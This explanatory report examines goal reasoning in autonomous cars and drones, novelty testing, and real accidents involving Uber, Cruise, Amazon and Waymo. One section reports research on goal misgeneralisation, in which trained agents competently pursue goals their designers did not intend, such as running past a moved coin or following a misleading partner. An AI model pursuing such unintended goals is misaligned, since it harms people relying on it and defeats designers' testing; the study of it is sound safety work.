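| A parameter | In rain, stays three seconds behind the car ahead instead of two | Lowers its top speed in gusty wind | The goal and the permitted range |
| The active goal, replaced by another stored one | Breaks off a trip to recharge | Abandons a delivery and flies home | The list of goals and the conditions for switching |
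| A subgoal, composed from known goals and actions | Finds a fallen tree across a narrow lane and backs into a driveway to let a fire engine reach it | Finds a dog in the customer's garden and hovers over the roof until it goes indoors | The final goals and the building blocks |
| A goal learned in operation | Comes to pass horses slowly for the horses' sake | Comes to keep away from nesting birds | A learning method and some source of feedback |

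A composed subgoal serves a goal that the agent already had. The car backs into the driveway to clear the way for the fire engine, and if the engine turned off the lane, the car would have no reason to move. A learned goal does not depend on another goal in this way, but the difference can be hard to see from outside. If a car slows down for horses because a frightened horse might run into it, slowing down is a subgoal of avoiding collisions. If it also slows down for a horse behind a strong fence, where no collision is possible, it may have learned a goal that its designers never gave it.

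Research papers define "goal reasoning" differently. *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (2024) uses the term only for choosing from a predefined set of goals. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) uses it for any continual reasoning by an agent about its goals, including changing them. A developer who advertises goal reasoning may therefore mean the capability in any row of the table except perhaps the top one.

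### A battery at 14 per cent

The low battery that sends a car to recharge in Sifakis's 2026 architecture is one example of a failed *operating condition*. An operating condition is something that must be true of the agent itself if it is to do its job, and there are four types:

- survival, such as having enough energy and memory
- safety and security, such as being free of faults and intrusions
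- self-fulfilment, which means keeping knowledge and skills up to date
- social recognition, which means that other agents accept its work

When a condition fails, the agent filters its candidate goals by feasibility, then by the rules, and then by value. Suppose a car's battery falls to 14 per cent, just below its 15 per cent threshold, which leaves enough charge for 40 kilometres. The car has four candidate goals. Its base is 50 kilometres away, so returning there is not feasible. One charging station is on a street closed to traffic, so the rules exclude it. Station A is 5 kilometres away and has a 40-minute queue, while station B is 15 kilometres away and has no queue. If the car's value system mainly counts time, the car selects B, and reaching B becomes a transient goal.

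Sifakis allows designers to store the set of candidates in advance, generate it from rules or determine it by machine learning. With a stored set, the car only switches to a goal it already had. With rules, it could also compose a subgoal, such as reaching the nearest free charger outside the closed area. Machine learning might produce candidates that nobody had listed, but each would still have to serve a condition that the designers wrote. The mechanism can therefore switch goals and compose some subgoals, but it has no step for learning or discovering new goals, which Sifakis says could enrich an agent's decisions in a changing environment.

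The conditions can be abstract. In one of Sifakis's examples, a factory robot with faulty sensors delivers packages to the wrong places, and the other machines stop relying on it. To restore their trust, it might request a check of its sensors, make test deliveries or ask people to verify its work. But the robot can respond only because someone made the other machines' trust an operating condition. A car parked beside a rising river may meet every condition on its list until the water reaches its battery. If there are no candidate goals, the agent forms no intention to correct the problem.

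In the 2018 version of the framework, Sifakis included the list of goals in the knowledge written at design time. During operation, the agent could add other knowledge, such as detected failures and estimates of how its surroundings behave.

### Goal-driven autonomy

Researchers working with the US Navy built an agent that can change its goals in response to events outside it. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, called it ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events. They tested it in a simulator that the Navy uses for training. In one scenario, ARTUE controls a ship carrying cargo when a severe storm arises. Its response has four steps:

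1. *Detect a discrepancy.* For each action in its plan, the agent has an expectation of what the world should look like afterwards. It expected calm weather, but it observes signs of a storm.
2. *Explain the discrepancy.* The agent looks for a cause that would account for the observation, in this case an approaching storm.
3. *Formulate a goal.* Given the explanation, the agent adds the goal of taking shelter.
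4. *Manage the goals.* Each pending goal has a level of importance. Taking shelter outranks delivering the cargo, so the agent sends that goal to its planner first.

ARTUE formulated goals using rules that experts had written by hand. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, acknowledge that ARTUE could not respond to a situation for which it had no rule. Although it was built to handle unexpected events, its designers therefore had to anticipate those events, at least in outline. Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, add that agents of this type need a definition of what counts as a discrepancy.

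Powell and colleagues tried to replace the hand-written rules with learning. Their agent, T-ARTUE, asks an expert which goal to adopt and stores the answer with a description of the situation, made up of 40 to 70 facts. When something unexpected happens later, it looks for the most similar stored case. The basic measure of similarity is

(total weight of the stored facts that also hold now) / (total weight of all the stored facts)

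At first every fact has a weight of 1. Suppose a stored case has 50 facts, and only ten of them hold in the next storm, including the one that signals a storm. The similarity is 10/50, or 0.2, so the agent may fail to recognise that it should take shelter again. If it learns to cut the weight of every other fact to 0.01, the similarity rises to 1.09/1.49, or about 0.73.

The researchers trained T-ARTUE on 30 trials of each of two scenarios, with a program simulating the expert, and repeated the training ten times. They compared its performance with ARTUE's using hand-written rules. T-ARTUE reached 90 per cent of ARTUE's level after 5 trials in the submarine hunt and after 15 in the storm. It made an average of 26.9 queries per training run in the submarine hunt and 11.2 in the storm.

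T-ARTUE also needed an expert to criticize its mistakes. When the expert never did, it sometimes failed catastrophically, because its questions could not correct a false assumption it had made early on. In an example from Powell and colleagues, the agent might be right to take shelter but do so partly for the wrong reason, that a helicopter was at a particular position during the first storm.

T-ARTUE learned when to switch goals, but only to types of goal that its planner already accepted. It also depended on an expert who knew the right goal, and in a situation that nobody had foreseen, the expert might not know it.

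### Is a separate goal-making module necessary?

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that a capable planner makes goal-driven autonomy (GDA) methods unnecessary. Their agent has one permanent goal, to minimise cost. It controls a navy ship that protects four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a grid of 49 squares. Moving adds 1 to the cost, a first hit on a cargo ship adds 20, and its destruction adds another 80.

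At each step, the agent generates 30 possible arrangements of the submarines, plans five moves ahead in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. In 200 random worlds, it did better than both fixed patrols and patrols that reacted to attacks. Only a version that could see the submarines did better.

The agent began to patrol because this reduced its expected cost, although nobody had given it that goal and every move had a cost. For example, if five moves cost 5 and remove a 10 per cent chance of losing a cargo ship, which would cost 100, they prevent an average loss of 10. Patrolling is a composed subgoal in this case, and the agent drops it when it no longer reduces the expected cost.

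The experiment is weaker evidence against goal-driven autonomy than the paper suggests, because McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE in their own world. They compared their agent with simple strategies like those ARTUE had beaten. The planner also had the value of every relevant cost and a reasonable, though inaccurate, model of how submarines behave. The agent would not account for a new kind of harm that had no cost attached.

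Whether goals need their own machinery is still an open question. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, published in October 2026, takes a middle position in which the agent keeps explicit goals, which it can defer or repair when events interfere, but uses one planning method to formulate, refine and revise them.

### What SAIL-ON tested

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme in 2019 to find out how well AI systems cope with the unforeseen. Its *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defines a novel situation as one that violates an implicit or explicit assumption about agents, the environment or how they interact. One example is a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild. The programme, planned to last 42 months, had some teams build generators of novel situations and others build agents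 to deal with them. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists the teams' hierarchy of novelty, which runs from new objects and agents up to new rules, goals and events.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes tests of how agents handle unexpected changes in games including Monopoly. The evaluators kept their novelty generator secret so that teams could not prepare for particular changes. An agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, and the evaluators compared how often it won before and after the change.

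*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives an independent evaluator's results for one team. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents, with a change introduced partway through. A selection shows how much the results varied.

| Change to the game | Novelty detection accuracy | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
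| New class, easy | 40% | 71% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 29% |
| Changed attribute, medium | 90% | 94% |
| Changed representation, hard | 32% | 82% |

Four equally good players would each win 25 per cent of the games, so the hardest new classes removed nearly all of the agent's advantage. The best competing agent won 43 per cent of those games, although it was usually behind. The agent often failed to detect the changed representations but still won more games than before, presumably because those changes did not hurt its strategy, or even helped it.

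These early results come from the lower levels of the hierarchy and concern new ways of winning the same game. Even when a test changes the objective, the evaluators know the new one and can count how often the agent achieves it. SAIL-ON could therefore measure how well an agent adapts, but a tester on a real street may have no such score.

Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that a fully developed system should do more than recover from adverse events. They say it should be antifragile, like an immune system, and get better at handling such events by experiencing them.

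The problem persists in software agents based on language models. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers changed the environment so that a successful approach stopped working, but kept the objective the same and the task solvable. Performance dropped substantially, and skill at the original task did not reliably predict which agents would adapt. The agents that succeeded recognised the change, diagnosed it and revised their strategy, much as the goal-driven model prescribes.

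Other agents do propose tasks for themselves. One is Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues described in 2023 and which plays the building game Minecraft. A language model suggests the next task, such as making an iron pickaxe, based on what the character owns and what is nearby. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. But its instructions gave it the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible, so its tasks were subgoals of that aim. A bad choice in Minecraft also does no harm. A survey from August 2026, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, concludes that goal formulation is still largely domain-specific and that current systems mostly respond to prompts, preset objectives or reward functions.

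### Testing a goal that has no requirement

Engineers test a machine against requirements, which state what it should do. If a drone has a stored goal of returning home, they might require it to land with at least 10 per cent of its battery left, and they can fly it a thousand times to check. But suppose a drone learns in operation to keep away from nesting birds. Nobody has specified which birds matter, how far away the drone should stay, or how long a customer should wait, so a tester who watches it circle a tree for ten minutes cannot tell whether it is working properly.

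A composed subgoal is easier to assess than a learned goal because it has to serve a goal that has a requirement. Engineers can check whether the ship's patrols reduce cargo ship losses, but they can't check a learned goal this way.

Developers could test how the agent forms goals by exposing it to many surprises, as SAIL-ON did. The results would apply to surprises like those in the test, but vehicles on the road keep encountering other kinds. Developers could also have the agent check every new goal against fixed rules, like the filter in Sifakis's mechanism. The rules would block a goal that required a drone to enter closed airspace, but they might allow it to circle a tree for ten minutes. Or the agent could ask a person to approve each new goal, which takes time and makes that person responsible for judging it.

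A new goal can also conflict with the old ones. Each added goal doubles the number of possible combinations, and nobody has tested the ones that include the new goal. In the school bus case, a change to Waymo's forecasting software was enough to make two existing goals conflict. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 learned its own goals, testing one car would provide only weak evidence about the others, but if the cars shared what they learned, one bad goal could reach all 3,000.

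### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent that behaved well in training remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even when the reward is well written, because the intended goal and another goal may have led to the same behaviour throughout training, so nothing in training favoured the intended one.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues gave the first clear demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still skilfully avoiding obstacles and monsters. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the failure much less common.

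*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced that partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed, although it could observe that it was losing points.

A driverless car could have the same problem. Suppose a network learns to drive in a city where the car ahead nearly always obeys the traffic lights. The network might learn to obey the lights or to follow the car ahead. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the car ahead runs a red light. If that happens at one junction in 100,000, a test covering 10,000 junctions has about a 90 per cent chance of never revealing the difference.

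Later work has looked at how training could expose the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues noted that a wrong goal barely lowers the agent's average score if very few training levels, say one in 1,000, distinguish it from the intended goal. They proposed training on the levels with the most *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ran past the coin would have high regret on the levels where the coin had moved, so it would train on those levels more often. They proved that goal misgeneralisation can't occur if this training comes close enough to its mathematical ideal. In their grid-world experiments, practical versions were more robust than ordinary training but did not always reach the ideal.

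This method can only use situations that its level generator can produce. For the car, someone would have to think of including drivers who run red lights, or build a simulator varied enough to produce them by chance. The results still matter for designers who want to avoid the validation problem by forbidding new goals, because if their planner is a trained network, it may already have a goal they did not choose.

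### When the fixed list fails

A fixed list of goals is easier to test, but it also fails when something unforeseen happens. Suppose a car is carrying passengers out of a town threatened by a wildfire, and smoke blocks its cameras' view. Its stored response to poor visibility is to stop at the side of the road, which is normally sensible but could be fatal here. The designers chose that response because they assumed the roadside would be safer than the road ahead, and the fire has made that assumption false. Similarly, a drone that lands immediately when a motor falters could injure people if it is above a crowded stadium.

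*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a military test, based on SAIL-ON, that offers a way to weigh the two risks. An agent scores 1 if it completes its mission despite the novelty, 0.5 if it detects the novelty and aborts, and 0 if it fails. On this scale, an agent should improvise only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of success.

On a public road, a failed improvisation could be much worse than a score of 0. If success is worth 1, stopping is worth A and failure costs F, then improvising is better on average when the chance of success p satisfies

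p > (A + F) / (1 + F)

With A = 0.5 and F = 9, the car needs a 95 per cent chance of success. In the wildfire, stopping might be worth −8, so a chance above 10 per cent would be enough. The case for letting a machine form its own goals is therefore strongest where its fallback is dangerous. But the car has to recognise that it is in such a situation and estimate its chance of success at something it has never tried.

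Companies that run robotaxis or delivery drones have so far relied on fallbacks and people, and none appears to claim that its vehicles learn new goals in service. A robotaxi that can't resolve a situation stops or asks a remote assistant, and a delivery drone typically returns to base or lands. Engineers set new priorities. DARPA observed in 2019 that autonomous vehicles handled novelty by retraining on many miles of driving that included the previously unanticipated events. In Waymo's 2025 and 2026 recalls, engineers similarly diagnosed the problem after an incident and updated the software. The school bus update changed the order of two existing goals and was finished 56 days after the first known case.

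## How do the difficulties combine in real accidents?

Developers provide fallbacks and human supervisors because they expect the software to make mistakes. In the accidents described here, the software made a mistake and the safeguard failed to correct it. Investigators could reconstruct the two car crashes to a fraction of a second because the cars had recorded what their software detected, predicted and decided.

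### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at a point with no crosswalk. The car was driving a test route with one employee at the wheel to supervise. The official investigation report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records in detail how the software classified the woman.

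| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
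| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's radar detected her when she was about 107 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not work out her speed or direction, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build a new history, it assumed she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

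At a normal walking pace, she would have covered almost 8 metres in those 5.6 seconds. If the software had kept two of her positions from a second apart, it could have calculated that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, without knowing what kind of object she was. Recognising her as a pedestrian would have helped only partly, because the software did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from her movement, and only while it continued to classify her as a pedestrian.

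The software determined 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, and also how quickly the braking could build up. The car could no longer avoid the woman within those limits. In such a case, Uber's design made the software wait one second in case the alarm was false, without alerting the supervisor. If a crash was still unavoidable after that, the software would sound an alert and slow down gently, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour, and she died at the scene.

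The delay mattered, and so did the limit on how quickly braking could build up. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 56 kilometres an hour. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second wait and let the braking build up four times as fast. With both changes and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 37 kilometres an hour.

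The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and could have avoided the crash.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17, its system would have avoided her, and in the other three it would have cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

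The sequence began with an ambiguous object. The software made the problem worse by discarding the pedestrian's movement history, and the one-second wait used up most of the remaining time. The supervisor, who was the main safeguard, wasn't watching the road.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise crash in San Francisco began with a different error. On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was driving with nobody on board. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

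The robotaxi and a Nissan in the next lane had just set off from a red light when a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane first, and the software correctly predicted that she would clear it in time. The car therefore kept accelerating, from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour while she was in its lane. Koopman points out that Californian law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

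Oncoming traffic then made her stop in front of the Nissan. By this time, 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of two other road users hitting each other. The Nissan struck her at 35 kilometres an hour, and the robotaxi soon could no longer track her continuously.

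She entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. According to Exponent, the car could have avoided her if it had started braking then. Half a second later, it sent the command to brake in response to an unidentified object in the road, and it hit her at 30 kilometres an hour.

According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car's perception system had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. The first error was in the environment model, which included both of them but not the possibility that they would collide.

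The robotaxi's next error was to register a side impact, when it had hit the woman with its front bumper and run over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with her underneath, and set off again a twentieth of a second later to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent traced the decision to drive on to three errors. The software did not detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about the car's own location. Pulling over was Cruise's way of reaching a minimal risk condition. It would have been sensible after a minor side collision, but here it caused further injury.

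One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one of its wheels was slipping, which the software treated as a problem with its ability to move accurately. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

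Exponent found no hardware or software fault. The components worked as specified, but the specification was inadequate for this situation. Engineers call this a *functional insufficiency*, which a search for broken parts will not reveal.

### Amazon's drones

Amazon's MK30 delivery drones have had two pairs of crashes with different causes. The first pair happened in rain at a test site in Oregon in December 2024. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that wrong lidar readings had caused the software to register a landing and switch off the drones' motors in mid-air. An earlier Amazon drone had contact switches underneath to confirm a landing, but the MK30 did not.

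The second pair happened during commercial deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, in clear, calm weather. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a copy of the official factual report on an independent website, gives the times:

- 5:30 a.m.: a mobile crane arrives at a building site about 2 kilometres from Amazon's depot.
- 6:58 a.m.: Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions.
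- 7:30 to 8:00 a.m.: workers raise the crane.
- 9:47 a.m.: the first drone leaves the depot.
- 9:49 a.m.: it hits the crane, and its battery catches fire.

A second drone hit the same crane at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). Nobody was hurt.

The crew normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The morning scan was accurate, but it was out of date within about an hour, and the next one wasn't due for several hours. The second collision is harder to excuse because, if the second drone flew the same route at the same pace, it left the depot at about 9:56, around seven minutes after the first had crashed.

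The height of the first impact is uncertain. The drone last recorded an altitude of about 61 metres, when it was 46 metres from the crane. The crane's operator estimated that the boom extended to 60 metres and that the drones had struck it between 46 and 50 metres up. If the flight data are right, a slightly higher route might have cleared the boom that morning, but this model of crane can reach 92 metres.

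DroneDJ quotes an Amazon spokesperson who said the company's internal review found no issue with the drones or the supporting technology. Amazon nonetheless introduced more thorough visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reports that it planned to resume deliveries two days after the crashes. Either the drones worked as intended and Amazon's design depended on people to notice a new crane on the route, or the drones should have detected the crane themselves and something in them failed. The factual report does not establish which, and it gives no probable cause.

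### The cases side by side

The table also includes a 2026 case in which a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB's findings on that incident are still preliminary.

| Case | Perception | Environment model | Goals and planning | Knowledge | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Began it: kept reclassifying the woman | Made it worse: lost her earlier positions | Made it worse: waited a second before acting | Did not include crossing away from a crosswalk as a goal | Human supervisor |
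| Cruise, 2023 | Made it worse: lost track of the woman, misread the impact | Began it: did not foresee the first collision | Made it worse: pulled over with her underneath | Map error helped trigger the pull-over | The pull-over itself; remote staff connected too late |
| Amazon tests, 2024 | Began it: wrong lidar readings in rain | Made it worse: concluded that the drones had landed | Cut the motors | – | No independent check that the drones were down |
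| Amazon crane, 2025 | Unknown | No crane on the planned route | Made it worse: a second drone followed the first | Began it: the scan was out of date | Rooftop scans |
| Waymo school bus, 2026 | Began it: unsure about the bus's signals | Made it worse: accepted a wrong answer | Drove past the bus | – | Remote assistant |

None of these accidents began with a bad choice of goals or a bad plan, although Sifakis considers planning the critical weakness of AI agents. Five well-documented cases can't refute him. An overcautious planner tends to block traffic rather than injure anyone, so its failures are less likely to lead to an accident investigation. But the cases show how harmful a reasonable plan can be when the agent is wrong about its situation.

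### Are the functions independent?

Sifakis and Harel describe autonomous behaviour as the result of five "mutually independent functions". This works well as a description of separate jobs, because each function has its own task and can fail in its own way. We can therefore say that the Cruise car perceived the woman and the Nissan correctly but did not predict their collision.

Statistical independence is a stronger condition, under which an error in one function does not change the chance of an error in the others. The accidents rule this out, and so does the architecture, since each function uses what the others produce. Sifakis and Harel do not claim statistical independence, but an engineer who read their phrase that way might test each function separately and expect the combination to be safe.

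The Cruise car shows why it isn't enough to test a decision rule on correct descriptions of events. Suppose its rule was to pull over after a side impact and stay put after running over a person. An engineer could test this rule on thousands of correctly described collisions, and it would choose the right goal every time. On 2 October, the car ran over a person but classified the collision as a side impact, so the rule chose the harmful goal of pulling over. Amazon's drones in Oregon failed in the same way when they switched off their motors in mid-air, which would have been the right thing to do after a landing.

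Errors in stored knowledge can also cause errors in perception, because the agent checks what it perceives against that knowledge. If the knowledge includes the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks, this check could discard a correct detection of a woman in the middle of the road.

An action can also cause a new perception error. The Cruise car's decision to brake came late, and the car ran over the woman. She ended up under it, where its body blocked the lidar's view and made the next perception task much harder.

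### Ten steps at 90 per cent

Sifakis uses a short calculation to show how quickly small failure rates compound. Language models can translate plain-language questions into database queries, but he puts their accuracy at generally below 90 per cent. If each translation has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

His example of ten database queries assumes that the errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Those assumptions may not hold for an agent that has to perceive, predict, choose and plan.

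If the steps do not fail independently, the sequence's success rate could be almost anything up to 90 per cent, so an engineer cannot work it out from the reliability of each step alone. Suppose all ten steps fail on the same 10 per cent of runs, perhaps because it is raining. Each step still works 90 per cent of the time, and so does the whole sequence. If each step instead fails on a different 10 per cent of runs, some step fails on every run and the sequence never succeeds.

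A shared cause of failure can make a sequence of steps more likely to succeed, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. But it makes a backup less effective, as when fog degrades a car's cameras and lidar together.

A human supervisor is also a backup, but the supervisor's alertness depends on the software. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in an automated system when it rarely fails. Suppose a car's software mishandles one hazard in 100, and a supervisor who sees this often enough to stay alert catches 90 per cent of the errors. One hazard in 1,000 then gets past both. If engineers make the software ten times better, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half of its errors, one hazard in 2,000 gets past both, which is only a twofold improvement.

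The other assumption, that nothing corrects the errors, is clearly wrong for a car. A car with a 10 per cent chance of an uncorrectable error in every tenth-of-a-second cycle would have only about a 4 per cent chance of going three seconds without one. Cars with imperfect perception drive for hours, so they must be correcting nearly all of their errors. A pedestrian whom the software misses in one cycle is usually still there in the next, and the car has travelled only a metre or two.

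Some simple numbers show how much a correction is worth. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of the errors at each of the ten steps, and the agent then tries again with a 90 per cent chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972

and the chance that all ten succeed rises from 35 to about 75 per cent. If whatever caused the first error is still present, the second attempt may have only a 30 per cent chance of success. The figure for all ten steps is then about 45 per cent, so repetition helps much less when the cause persists.

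The Uber car's classification errors were not independent, because whatever made the woman hard to classify was present in every cycle. At ten cycles a second, the car would have had 56 chances to classify her correctly before the impact. Even with only a 50 per cent chance of success each time, independent errors would produce 56 failures in a row about once in 70 quadrillion cases. The software also discarded some of its earlier information about her whenever it changed her classification, so new data that should have improved its prediction sometimes made it worse.

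In San Francisco, wheel slip prompted the correction. This signal did not depend on the cameras, the lidar or the software's classification of the collision, so it could reveal a problem that they had missed. But the wheel began to slip only after the car had started dragging the woman. Such feedback works best when an agent can wait for it before doing anything it can't undo. If the car had stayed still for another ten seconds, the remote assistants would have been connected before it moved.

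### What the investigations cannot establish

Accident investigators start with a crash and work backwards, so they learn little about how often the same weakness did no harm. Suppose they find that a car reclassified a pedestrian several times before hitting her. If it does this with one pedestrian in 1,000, repeated reclassification is a strong warning sign. But if it does this with half of all pedestrians, nearly all of those encounters end safely, and something else must have made this one fatal.

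Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and supervisors told NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Either the software or the supervisors must have coped with many of these encounters, but the investigation does not include a count. Uber's earlier crash record gave little indication of the danger. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle had struck the Uber car. There is also no public count of the mornings when a crane went up after Amazon's scan and no drone hit it.

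Technical difficulty is also hard to separate from company decisions. The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. This ranking seems too hard on the supervisor, given that the NTSB also described people as very poor at monitoring automation. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had also caught 18 supervisors breaking its phone policy in the preceding year, yet it rarely checked the recordings from the in-car cameras.

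Classifying a person with a bicycle at night was a technical problem, but Uber fixed several of the other weaknesses within nine months. It made the software keep an object's movement history, added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, and found a way to leave Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software recognised the woman at 88 metres and braked in time. This suggests that the company could have prevented the crash with the technology available at the time, although a test is much easier to pass when the engineers already know what will happen.

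An investigation's findings also depend on who commissioned it and what they asked. Koopman notes that safety engineering was outside the scope of both reports on the Cruise crash. Smith (2024), writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, observes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Smith adds that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention those at General Motors.

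Quinn Emanuel focused on how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman and left out that it had then dragged her, according to documents reviewed by Bloomberg News (Fortune, 2024). On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging. The suspension is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the cars were.

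## Which designs make the difficulties smaller?

After the Tempe crash, Uber corrected its software one weakness at a time, which works only for weaknesses that engineers have already found. Sifakis and Harel doubt that anyone can find them all in advance. One catalogue they cite lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, and traditional safety engineering would need a way to detect, contain and recover from each. Designers therefore also use measures that reduce many difficulties at once, such as limiting where a vehicle goes or adding a simple controller that can take over, though all of these measures have drawbacks.

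### Limiting where and when the machine works

The simplest measure is to keep the vehicle away from situations it handles badly, usually with a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that the vehicle may not cross. A lower speed also helps, because the vehicle doesn't have to perceive and predict so far ahead. With hard braking, it needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour, but about 20 metres from 30 miles an hour.

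Companies have chosen different limits. In September 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles authorised Cruise to run a commercial service in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour. Waymo's authorisation covered roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour, and both companies could operate in rain and light fog. When Amazon opened its drone service in Tolleson in 2024, it delivered parcels of up to five pounds, and only in daylight and favourable weather.

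Operators also tighten their limits when something goes wrong, as Waymo did in 2026 when it stopped driving on freeways and later paused its San Francisco service in heavy rain. Such limits can make a service unavailable when people most want it. They work only if someone notices that conditions have changed, since rain can start in the middle of a trip. Unusual events can still happen inside a geofence, even on familiar roads. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route many times before the fatal crash.

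### Maps made in advance

Within a limited area, an operator can map every lane, kerb and traffic light. The map gives the car the position of each signal and the layout of each roundabout before its sensors can detect them. Sifakis and Harel recommend maps at three levels of detail, one for each time scale of an agent's goals. The agent uses a road network to choose the route, and a plan of lanes and junctions, with their traffic rules, for manoeuvres. The most detailed map combines stored information with live sensor data and has to be updated continuously.

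Operators cannot update their maps as soon as streets change. Suppose a city has 2,000 kilometres of streets, and each kilometre changes about once a year because of roadworks, new signs or repainted lanes. If the operator takes three days to correct the map after a change, about 16 kilometres are out of date at any moment. A car that drives 200 kilometres a day around the city will cross an outdated stretch once or twice a day.

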